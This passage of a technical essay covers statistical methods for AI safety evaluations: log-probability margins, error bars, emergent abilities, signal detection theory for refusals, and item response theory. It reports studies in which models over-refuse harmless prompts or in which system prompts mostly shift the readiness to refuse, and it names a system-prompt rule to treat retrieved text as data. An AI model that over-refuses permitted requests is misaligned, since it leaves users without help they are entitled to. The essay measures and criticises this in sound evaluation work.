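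The spread also matters for versions A and B, which both pass 99% of items although their typical margins are 6 and 2 nats. If both sets of margins are normal, B's standard deviation must be 0.86 nats, a third of A's. B's margins then have the same distribution as A's divided by three, as they would if someone had rescaled all the logits. A tester who watched only the mean margin would see a large drop, even though the ratio of mean to standard deviation had not changed.

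Real margins may not be normally distributed. Suppose 99% of items have margins centred on 6 nats with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the other 1%, perhaps requests in a language poorly covered in safety training, have margins of −2. The pass rate is 99%. If every margin in the large group falls by half a nat, the mean margin again moves by about 4.7 standard errors in a comparison with 500 items per version. The failure rate stays at 1% because almost none of the items in that group come near zero.

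If instead the neglected group grows from 1% to 2% of items, the failure rate doubles. The mean margin falls by only 0.08 nats, or 0.7 standard errors, while the pass rate falls by 1.3 standard errors. Neither change would be conclusive with 500 items, but the pass rate detects this shift better. The normal formula would also badly underestimate the original failure rate, putting it at about 1 in 4,300 when it is really 1 in 100. Forecasts of rare failures therefore need a model of the lower tail, not of the average.

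The tail can grow without a change in the mean. Another commenter on van Zwet's post, Mathias, describes two groups with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The share below −0.5 is 31% in the first and 40% in the second, so a test of proportions detects a difference but a test of means does not. Van Zwet replied that whether to call such a result spurious is to some extent a matter of opinion. In a safety evaluation, the difference would be a real increase in failures. If version A's spread grew by 20% and its mean stayed at 6 nats, its failure rate would rise from 1% to 2.6%.

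Testers can guard against some of this. For trials in which many patients have no seizures at all, van Zwet suggests that it can make sense to compare the proportion of zeros and, separately, the number of seizures among the other patients. Testers could similarly report the share of items with margins below zero and the typical margin among the rest. If a few extreme values dominate the average, a tester can compare the ranks of the margins with a Mann–Whitney test. When the data are normal, this test is 95% as efficient as a comparison of means, so it needs about 5% more items.

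### Noise from sampling and noise from items

So far each item has had a fixed result. When a tester samples replies at temperature 1, the same model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of items. He writes the score on item $i$ as

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the model's expected score on the item and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one particular sample. For a pass-or-fail score, $x_i$ is the probability of passing. If the items are a random draw from a much larger population of possible items, the variance of the average score is

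$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $\epsilon_i$.

In Miller's example, the probability of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. The variance from items is then 1/12 and the variance from sampling is 1/6, so two thirds of the total is sampling noise. Averaging two samples per item cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

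Next-token probabilities reach that limit immediately. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the tester can use the probability of the correct token as the score, which makes $\epsilon_i$ zero. The 1/12 remains because a different set of questions would still give a different average.

How much reading the probabilities helps a safety test depends on how the failures are distributed. If a model has a 1% chance of failing on every item, all the noise in its pass rate comes from sampling, and using the probabilities would remove it completely. If another model always fails on 1% of items and never on the others, there is no sampling noise to remove. Both models pass 99% of items on average, but reading the probabilities or sampling each item many times would tell them apart.

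Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the luck, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In his example, every item with a passing probability above a half becomes a certain pass and every other item a certain failure. The variance from items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the original total variance. The expected score can also change. If the passing probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero.

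Graded scores also don't correct for similarity between test items. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. A safety test that rewords a few dozen harmful requests hundreds of times has the same weakness, and the margins on those rewordings would be just as closely related as the passes and failures. Many evaluations don't report error bars. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) describes the adoption of error bars as uneven.

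Averaging the probabilities that Miller recommends as scores, unlike averaging log-probability margins, gives the expected pass rate directly, without assuming normality. Items that the model passes comfortably contribute little to changes in this average. If there are only two possible continuations, a fall in the margin from 10 nats to 6 lowers the probability of the safe one from 99.995% to 99.75%, while a fall from 2 nats to −2 lowers it from 88% to 12%. Both falls count equally in the mean margin. The average probability is therefore a safer summary of present behaviour, but the mean margin is more sensitive to changes among items that the model still passes.

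Miller limits his recommendation to evaluations without a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. When a model reasons first, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the tester has to sample again.

### Do sudden jumps come from the scoring?

A pass/fail threshold can also distort a trend by making gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might then appear without warning. If the jumps came only from the scoring, a graded score would give that warning.

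In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most apparent emergent abilities result from how the models are scored. Suppose a model must get $L$ tokens right, each with probability $q$. If errors are independent, which is only roughly true, the probability of a fully correct answer is $q^L$. For a five-token answer, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.7 raises accuracy from 3% to 17%, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy to 59%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden gain in accuracy. A small test makes the gain look more abrupt, because 100 questions cannot reliably distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero.

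*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would need changing to make them correct. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on plain accuracy. The paper also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, both of which score each answer 1 or 0.

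Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that a graded score did not remove. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them about every 43 billion training tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the pretraining loss (the average negative log-probability of the next token) fell. On the other four, including the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The turning point remained when they rescored the two exams with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

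Du and colleagues also showed how a graded score can improve without any gain in skill. On a four-option exam, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it is no more skilled at answering the questions. They suspect that this explains part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues reported for Google's LaMDA models. By Du and colleagues' reckoning, only the largest of those models beat the score for random guessing.

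They make a similar objection to measuring only the likelihood of the correct option. Correct and incorrect options can both become more likely as a model improves at language in general, but exam performance depends on the gap between them, which is a reason to use margins.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026) that some jumps depend on luck in training. They trained small models to add numbers, with 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump if one model failed and the next larger one succeeded.

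In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, some of the models stayed near 0% accuracy because they failed to answer in the required format, and the rest reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The models also formed two groups when scored by their loss on MMLU, which is a graded measure, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses had a single peak (p < 0.001). With 5% MMLU questions, groups were visible in the loss but not in the accuracy.

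These models were small or partly reset, so the result may not hold for full training runs of large models. It does show that a graded score does not always change smoothly. The answer format also matters for forced-choice safety tests, since a sudden change in the margin between two labels could come from the model learning to use the labels rather than from a change in its behaviour.

Schaeffer et al. were probably right that thresholds produced many of the reported jumps. But Du et al. and Zhao et al. give good reasons to think that some jumps are real, and in those cases a margin might stay flat until the jump happens.

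### Graded scores as predictors

Whether graded scores are more useful in practice depends partly on what they predict. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this for a common problem in pretraining, choosing the best training data from experiments on small models. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 3 random seeds. They then ranked the collections by how well the small models did and checked, for every pair, whether the higher-ranked collection also gave better accuracy at 1 billion parameters, measured on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of pairs.

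The researchers compared accuracy at small scale with four graded scores:

| Small-scale score | What it averages over questions |
|---|---|
| Correct probability | Probability of the correct answer |
| Total probability | Combined probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong |
| Normalised correct probability | Correct answer's share of that total |
| Margin | Probability of the correct answer minus that of the likeliest wrong one |

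For most of the small model sizes, correct probability and total probability predicted at least as well as any other score, and they predicted clearly better than accuracy on five of the ten benchmarks. On two coding benchmarks outside the ten, where small models almost never succeed, switching from accuracy to correct probability raised the share of right decisions from near chance to about 80%. The same switch did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues attribute the gains to less variation between random seeds on some tasks and a wider spread between collections on others.

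The margin did not show these gains and, like the normalised probability, followed much the same trend as accuracy. As the small experiments approached the full training budget, accuracy and the margin tended to overtake the two simpler scores, which sometimes got worse.

This result is surprising if the size of a margin contains so much more information than its sign. It may be partly because the small models were far from saturation. The formula gives a saving of about 1.6 times at middling accuracy, compared with 14 times at 99%, so there was less to gain. The variation that mattered came from training runs and collections of text as well as from questions, and a finer score per question cannot correct for a training run that went badly.

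Total probability counts wrong answers in a model's favour, and Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it works because it reflects exposure to the subject. A small model that assigns fairly high probability to every answer to a chemistry question has probably been trained on some chemistry, even if it can't yet pick the right answer. The margin also loses this signal, because it subtracts the wrong answer. Du and colleagues' objection still stands, because a score can predict later skill well but measure present skill poorly.

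The margin in *DataDecide* is a difference of probabilities, not of log-probabilities. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.002 and the wrong one 0.001, the difference is 0.001, but the log-probability margin is 0.69 nats, the same as for 0.6 and 0.3. None of the four scores is a log-probability margin, and none of the models had safety training. The experiment is still the most careful comparison of its kind, and it does not support the idea that a margin predicts better than a pass rate simply because it is graded.

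## Telling harmful from harmless versus leaning towards refusal

A model may start refusing more harmful prompts because it has become better at telling them from harmless ones, or because it now refuses more prompts of every kind. Both changes raise the pass rate and the average margin on harmful prompts. Evaluators can distinguish them with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, by also measuring the model's responses to harmless prompts.

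### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory treats each prompt as producing some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful prompts produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. For example, a question about killing a Python process can look more dangerous than it is. The model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Refusing a harmful prompt is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. If only refusals count as safe, the hit rate $H$ is the pass rate on harmful prompts. The false-alarm rate $FA$ is the over-refusal rate.

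In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Let $d'$ be the distance between the two means and put zero halfway between them, so that harmless prompts centre on $-d'/2$ and harmful ones on $d'/2$. If the threshold is at $c$, then

$$H = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad FA = \Phi\left(-\frac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Let $z$ be the inverse of $\Phi$, so that $z(0.95)$ is 1.64 because 95% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.64. Applying $z$ to both equations, then subtracting and adding them, gives

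$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(FA)}{2}$$

The distance $d'$ is the model's sensitivity, and $c$ is its criterion. A criterion of zero means the threshold is halfway between the two groups. A negative criterion means the model refuses on less evidence than a halfway threshold would require.

Suppose a developer updates a model and its refusals change as follows:

| | Before | After |
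|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 95% | 98% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 10% | 25% |
| $z(H)$ | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| $z(FA)$ | −1.28 | −0.67 |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 2.93 | 2.73 |
| Criterion $c$ | −0.18 | −0.69 |

The pass rate on harmful prompts has improved by three points because the model has become readier to refuse. It is no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the developer had reached 98% through better sensitivity alone, with the criterion still at −0.18, refusals of harmless prompts would have fallen to about 5%. Lowering the criterion alone would have raised them to 19%. With 500 prompts of each kind in each run, the fall in sensitivity is about one standard error and may be due to chance, while the criterion has moved by more than five.

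A lower criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a needless refusal}}{\text{cost of a harmful reply}}\right)$$

If 1% of requests are harmful, the old criterion suits a developer who thinks one harmful reply is as bad as about 170 needless refusals, and the new one suits a developer who thinks it is as bad as about 650.

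A model with good sensitivity can still make many errors if its criterion is badly placed. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher $d'$ for its own refusals than GPT-5.2 (3.29 against 2.40). But its predictions were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5.2, because it predicted refusal far too readily ($c$ = −0.86).

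### Margins on harmless prompts

Researchers using the theory normally have to infer the evidence from yes-or-no responses, but a margin can measure it directly. For every prompt, harmful or not, let $M$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant reply. This is the usual margin for harmful prompts, while a positive value on a harmless prompt means the model wrongly favors refusal.

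The standardised margin gap is the difference between the two average margins, in units of their typical spread:

$$G = \frac{\bar M_{\text{harmful}} - \bar M_{\text{harmless}}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{harmful}}^2 + s_{\text{harmless}}^2}{2}}$$

Here $s_{\text{harmful}}$ and $s_{\text{harmless}}$ are the standard deviations of the margins in the two groups. If the margins in both groups are normal with the same standard deviation $s$, and the model refuses whenever $M$ is above zero, then $G$ equals $d'$ and the criterion equals minus the midpoint of the two group means, divided by $s$.

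The average margin on harmful prompts doesn't by itself show how well a model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, or how strongly it leans towards refusal. Suppose two invented models, X and Y, both have margins on harmful prompts that average 6 nats with a standard deviation of 2, so both refuse 99.9% of those prompts. On harmless prompts, with the same standard deviation, X's margins average −2 nats and Y's average +4. X therefore refuses 16% of harmless prompts, and its two averages are 4 standard deviations apart. Y refuses 98%, and its averages are 1 standard deviation apart. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that disguising the letters in a prompt can lead a real model to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. A test with only harmful prompts would record this as safety.

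The gap also removes anything that raises every margin equally, such as the lead that a stock refusal has after any prompt. That lead still affects the criterion, which should reflect a general readiness to refuse.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which harmless prompts the tester chooses. Almost any model would have a large gap between bomb-making requests and questions about the weather. Prompts like those in XSTest, where the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, give a smaller but more informative gap. Two models' gaps are comparable only if the tester used the same prompts and continuations for both.

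Measuring sensitivity from margins also takes fewer prompts. In the example of the updated model, with 500 prompts of each kind and normally distributed margins, the standard error of the change in sensitivity is about 0.19 when calculated from refusal rates and 0.13 when calculated from margins. Matching that precision with refusal rates would take about 2.2 times as many prompts.

The advantage of margins is greater when a model makes no mistakes. If it refuses all of 100 harmful prompts and none of 100 harmless ones, $z(H)$ and $z(FA)$ are infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts, which gives a $d'$ of 5.16. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the same correction gives 6.58. When there are no mistakes, the corrected $d'$ depends only on the number of prompts, whereas the margins can show how far apart the two groups are.

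### What doubling the logits changes

Suppose someone doubles every logit of a model. A margin between two first tokens, or between two answer labels, is a difference of logits, so it doubles exactly. Averages and standard deviations double too, and the factor of 2 cancels out of the gap. An invented example:

| | Original | Logits doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin, harmful prompts | +4 | +8 |
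| Mean margin, harmless prompts | −2 | −4 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 2 | 4 |
| Standardised gap $G$ | 3 | 3 |
| Criterion | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Refused at temperature zero (harmful / harmless) | 98% / 16% | 98% / 16% |
| Refused at temperature 1 (harmful / harmless) | 93% / 22% | 97% / 18% |

No margin changes sign, so the model behaves exactly as before at temperature zero. Someone who looked only at the mean margin on harmful prompts would think the model had become much safer. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, also treat raw margins as incomparable across models and scale them by the difference between harmful and harmless reference prompts.

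The last row shows that doubling does affect sampled replies. At temperature 1 the model sometimes picks the less probable option, which blurs the difference between the two groups. Larger logits reduce the blurring, so the $d'$ calculated from sampled refusals rises from about 2.25 to 2.7, while the gap stays at 3. That improvement matters to a tester who wants to know how often users will get a harmful reply, but it doesn't mean that the model ranks prompts by harm any better. Such sharpening is also one possible reason margins change with model size.

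For longer continuations, doubling the logits only approximately doubles the margin and can change its sign. Suppose a two-token refusal has token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a compliant reply has 0.4 and 0.55. The refusal is more likely, with a probability of 0.24 against 0.22. If a single alternative to the refusal's second token has the remaining 0.6, doubling the logits lowers the second token's probability from 0.4 to 0.31. If the compliant reply's second token has many alternatives, each improbable, its probability rises from 0.55 to nearly 1. The compliant reply is then more likely, at about 0.30 against 0.21. The gap is therefore exactly invariant only for single-token margins.

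### System prompts and the readiness to refuse

Developers often try to make a model safer by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether this improves a model's sensitivity or only moves its criterion. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority:

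| Family | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Answer | Answer directly when that is safe |
| Refuse | Put preventing harm first |
| Clarify | Ask when the user's intent is unclear |
| Evidence | Answer only with enough support |
| Hierarchy | Follow higher-priority instructions over lower ones |
| Source Isolation | Treat quoted or retrieved text as information, not orders |
| Safe Help | Offer limited help when full help is unsafe |
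| Transform | Classify or analyse harmful text without following it |

Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit prompts specified when to apply it, and prompts at the third level also explained what to do in uncertain cases. Each combination had three wordings, making 72 system prompts.

The researchers gave ten models with downloadable weights the same 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest, 600 of them unsafe and 250 safe, under every system prompt. To save money, they tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28–30 XSTest requests each. They calculated $d'$ and $c$ for each combination of model, family and clarity level, then used partial eta squared to measure the share of variation each factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

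| Factor | Data | Effect on sensitivity | Effect on criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | All 13 models | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Prompt family | Ten models, 850 requests | 0.063 | 0.360 |
| Prompt family | 13 models, same 28 requests | 0.060 | 0.215 |
| Clarity | All 13 models | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| Clarity | Ten models, 850 requests | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| Clarity | 13 models, same 28 requests | 0.013 | 0.098 |

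Prompt family had a small but statistically significant effect on sensitivity, and clarity had no significant effect. Prompt family and clarity both clearly shifted the criterion. The choice of model had a much larger effect than either, with partial eta squared of 0.914 for sensitivity and 0.942 for the criterion.

The average criterion was 0.553 with Answer prompts and 0.302 with Refuse prompts, and all 13 models refused more readily with Refuse prompts. At a sensitivity of 2.4, close to the study's average, that change would raise refusals from 74% to 82% of harmful requests and from 4% to 7% of harmless ones. Clearer prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback.

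Sensitivity ($d'$) is a difference between two $z$ values and the criterion ($c$) is half their sum, so changes in $c$ must be doubled to compare them with changes in $d'$. The doubled change in $c$ from Answer to Refuse prompts was 0.50, while sensitivity differed by 0.21 between Answer prompts (2.46) and Evidence prompts (2.25). The criterion moved more, but the effect on sensitivity was not negligible.

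The results for the three frontier models are weak evidence on their own. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe, so one changed reply to an unsafe request under a given system prompt moves the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. It is reassuring that the table shows the same pattern for the ten models with full data.

The way Gupta and Tanwisuth scored replies is a bigger limitation. A small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, saw each reply without the request. Only an outright refusal counted as refusing, so a model that answered a harmful request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative was scored as missing it, even though some of these replies were safe. One person also labelled 105 replies from the frontier models and agreed with the automated labels on 69% of them. The automated labels matched 18 of the 21 replies that the person had labelled as refusals.

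In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. Attaching a blank image to requests usually moved the criterion more than sensitivity, towards refusal in some models and away from it in others.

These results suggest that developers should be suspicious when a pass rate rises after a change of system prompt. System prompts might still improve sensitivity, since the researchers wrote theirs to vary priorities, not to maximise $d'$. If models differ mainly in their criteria, their results on many prompts might also reflect a common trait, how strictly each model refuses.

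### Unequal spreads

The formulas for $d'$ and $c$ assume that the evidence is equally spread out for harmful and harmless prompts. A single hit rate and false-alarm rate can't test this, but several thresholds can. If a tester varies the threshold and plots $z(H)$ against $z(FA)$, equal spreads give a straight line with a slope of 1. In general the slope is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}}$$

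so a slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more among harmful prompts.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran this test on factual questions. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures. The test used the average log-probability per token of each answer as the evidence for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, mostly between 0.52 and 0.84, which means that correct answers had more variable log-probabilities than incorrect ones.

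If refusals behave similarly, the updated model in the example may not have become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its two pairs of refusal rates lie on a line with a slope of 0.67, well within that range. A model whose evidence was 1.5 times as spread out for harmful prompts as for harmless ones could produce both pairs if only its threshold changed. The apparent fall in $d'$ from 2.93 to 2.73 would then come from wrongly assuming equal spread.

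Margins avoid this problem because the tester can measure both spreads directly. The tester can also avoid relying on the normal curve by using the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt has a higher refusal margin than a random harmless one. An AUC of 50% means no ability to tell the groups apart, and 100% means perfect separation. Rescaling all the margins doesn't change the AUC.

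Cacioli had predicted that temperature would move only the criterion, but raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 both moved the criterion and increased the AUC by 0.071 to 0.146. Accuracy fell, in one case from 59% to 34%, so the higher AUC did not mean the models had become more knowledgeable. Raising the temperature changes which answers a model gives as well as their log-probabilities, so the AUCs were calculated from different sets of answers. Margins between fixed continuations avoid this problem because the tester chooses the texts.

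In an exploratory part of the same study, a prompt asking for caution barely moved the criterion (by 0.01 to 0.11) but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. This is harder to reconcile with the results on system prompts. The models were small and were answering factual questions, not refusing harmful requests, but the result is still a reason not to assume that an instruction to be careful will move only the criterion.

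### A criterion measured on one test

Dong, Hu and colleagues (*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 2026) studied a different decision, whether a model should act or leave things alone. In an existing test of when to use software tools, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, and Phi used it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

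The criterion in such a test is relative to the test's own examples, because its zero is halfway between the two groups chosen for the test. To get a fixed zero, the researchers wrote 1,880 questions in which a rule determines how much an action would help. For instance, using a humidifier in a very dry room scores +2, and using a strong dehumidifier there scores −3. They then fitted a curve to the share of "Yes" answers at each score. Sensitivity is the curve's slope, and the criterion is the score at which the curve crosses 50%.

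Across 44 models, sensitivity rose with size within most families, but the criterion depended more on the particular model. For example, two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. The models' criteria on these questions were also almost uncorrelated with their criteria on three of four other tests, so safety testers can't assume that a criterion measured on one set of prompts will carry over to another.

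The experiment by Dong and colleagues supports separating sensitivity from criterion more strongly than the comparison of system prompts does, because it changed the models themselves. They added a vector to a model's internal activations that made it more likely to say "Yes", then trained the original model to imitate this altered copy. The criterion moved towards acting in all four models, although the change fell just short of significance in one. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of them, but the data for two were too noisy to rule out a meaningful change.

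Two other findings complicate a simple reading of the theory. First, the models responded to whether an action helped but hardly at all to how much. "Yes" answers jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and were roughly flat on either side. Second, some of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No". The researchers separated the two by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. For four of 16 models, this preference accounted for most of the apparent reluctance. Forced-choice safety tests face the same problem, and reversing the question is a useful check.

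### Stated base rates and post-training

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) calculated signal detection measures directly from log-probabilities. He asked six base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The margin was the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options. He calculated $d'$ from the AUC of these margins and $c$ from their signs.

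In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. Those answers alone contain almost no information about sensitivity, but the margins still ranked the texts. In some cases the ranking was backwards, with human texts getting higher "AI" scores than AI texts. A shift in the criterion can't produce this, because moving the criterion doesn't change the order of the texts.

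To test the theory, Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. This should change how readily they answer "AI" (the criterion) but not how well they tell the texts apart ($d'$). Over 72 comparisons, the criterion moved by an average of 1.19 and $d'$ by 0.14. The prediction held only roughly, since the change in $d'$ was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 comparisons. In 24 comparisons the criterion didn't move at all, because the model kept giving nearly every text the same answer. In the 14 comparisons where answers varied enough for both measures to move freely, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and $d'$ in only three.

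The size of the shift in nats can be compared with an ideal. Someone who used the stated share perfectly would move the log-odds of every text by

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \log 16 = 2.77$$

The base models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats, while five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93 nats, well beyond the ideal.

Part of this difference was a change of scale, as the margins varied more in the post-trained models. Among texts of the same kind, their standard deviation was 0.21–0.53 nats in the base models and 0.61–2.89 nats in the post-trained ones. The stated share shifted the margins by 0.9–3.3 of these standard deviations in the base models and 2.0–5.3 in the post-trained models, so the two groups overlapped considerably.

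Post-training made the log-odds on this task more extreme but worsened the models' judgment, lowering $d'$ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. It greatly improved several models' answers on another task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The study did not test refusals, and safety training may affect them differently. But a tester who compares raw margins before and after post-training can't assume that a nat means the same thing in both models, and should also report the standardised gap, $d'$.

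## Latent-trait models of pass-fail and graded answers

If some models are simply stricter than others, a model that refuses one prompt should be more likely to refuse others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational and aptitude tests, describes this pattern. It gives each model a trait level, such as how strictly it refuses, and each test item a difficulty and a discrimination. These numbers together predict how likely a given model is to pass a given item.

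### Difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter model is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's trait level and $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, not a standard deviation. The difficulty $b$ is the trait level at which a model passes the item half the time. The discrimination $a$ is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level.

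Take a lenient model with $\theta = 0$, a strict one with $\theta = 1$, and three invented items:

| Item | $a$ | $b$ | Lenient model passes | Strict model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a bomb recipe | 1 | −2 | 88% | 95% |
| The same request disguised as fiction | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| Vague question about mixing medicines | 0.5 | 1 | 38% | 50% |

The expected pass rates are 51% and 73%, and most of the difference comes from the disguised request. The plain request is too easy to separate the two models, and passing the vague question depends only weakly on strictness.

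The trait estimate therefore depends on which items a model passes, as well as how many. Suppose two models each take three items: a plain request, a disguised request and a vague question. One fails only the vague question, and the other fails only the disguised request. Both have a pass rate of two thirds, but the trait levels that best fit their answers are about 1.5 for the first model and about −0.1 for the second. With only three items, both estimates have standard errors above 1, so real tests need many more items.

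An item's Fisher information, $a^2P(1-P)$, measures how much it contributes to the precision of the estimate of $\theta$. The standard error of $\theta$ is roughly one over the square root of the total information. For a model halfway between the two models in the table, the disguised request contributes 1.00 and the other items contribute 0.07 and 0.06. An item that a model passes 99% of the time contributes about a twenty-fifth as much as an equally discriminating item that it passes half the time.

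### From margins to passes

Item response theory doesn't need margins, but a simple assumption about margins leads to nearly the same formula. Suppose a model's margin on an item is

$$M = a(\theta - b) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $s$ nats. The noise covers whatever is peculiar to one model and one item, such as a phrase that happened to be common in that model's training data. If the model passes whenever $M$ is above zero, then

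$$P(\text{pass}) = P\big(\varepsilon > -a(\theta-b)\big) = \Phi\left(\frac{a(\theta-b)}{s}\right)$$

This is the two-parameter model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. The two curves are almost identical after a change of scale, since $\Phi(x)$ is within 0.01 of $\sigma(1.702x)$ for every $x$. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) includes the constant 1.702 in its formula.

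The pass probability depends on $a$ and $s$ only through their ratio, so a tester cannot estimate either one separately from pass-fail data. Suppose the margin on one item rises by 4 nats per unit of the trait, with noise of 2 nats, and the margin on another rises by 1 nat per unit, with noise of 0.5 nats. A model one unit above the difficulty of both items passes each 98% of the time, but its typical margin is 4 nats on the first and 1 nat on the second. A tester who records the margins can plot them against $\theta$ for each item and estimate $a$ from the slope and $s$ from the scatter.

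Margins also make the estimate of $\theta$ more precise. Each recorded margin contributes information of $(a/s)^2$ whatever the model's trait level, while a pass or fail contributes only a fraction of that, calculated earlier for dichotomised margins as 7% at a pass rate of 99%. If a model passes every item, the best-fitting $\theta$ from pass-fail data is infinite, and researchers avoid this by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely. Pass-fail data from items that every model passes cannot help at all, although the models' margins on those items could still differ. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of about 21,000 items because every generative model gave the same answer, and safety items made up a large share of them.

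The margin version, however, needs a scale parameter for each language model as well as a trait level. Doubling a language model's logits, as in the earlier example, doubles its single-token margins. No single new value of $\theta$ can describe this, because doubling $a(\theta-b)$ would require a trait level of $2\theta - b$, which changes with the item's $b$.

### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

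If we multiply every $\theta$ and $b$ in the table by 15 and add 100, and divide every $a$ by 15, the two models have trait levels of 100 and 115, as if on an IQ scale. Every value of $a(\theta-b)$ stays the same, and so does every predicted pass rate, so no data could distinguish between the two scales.

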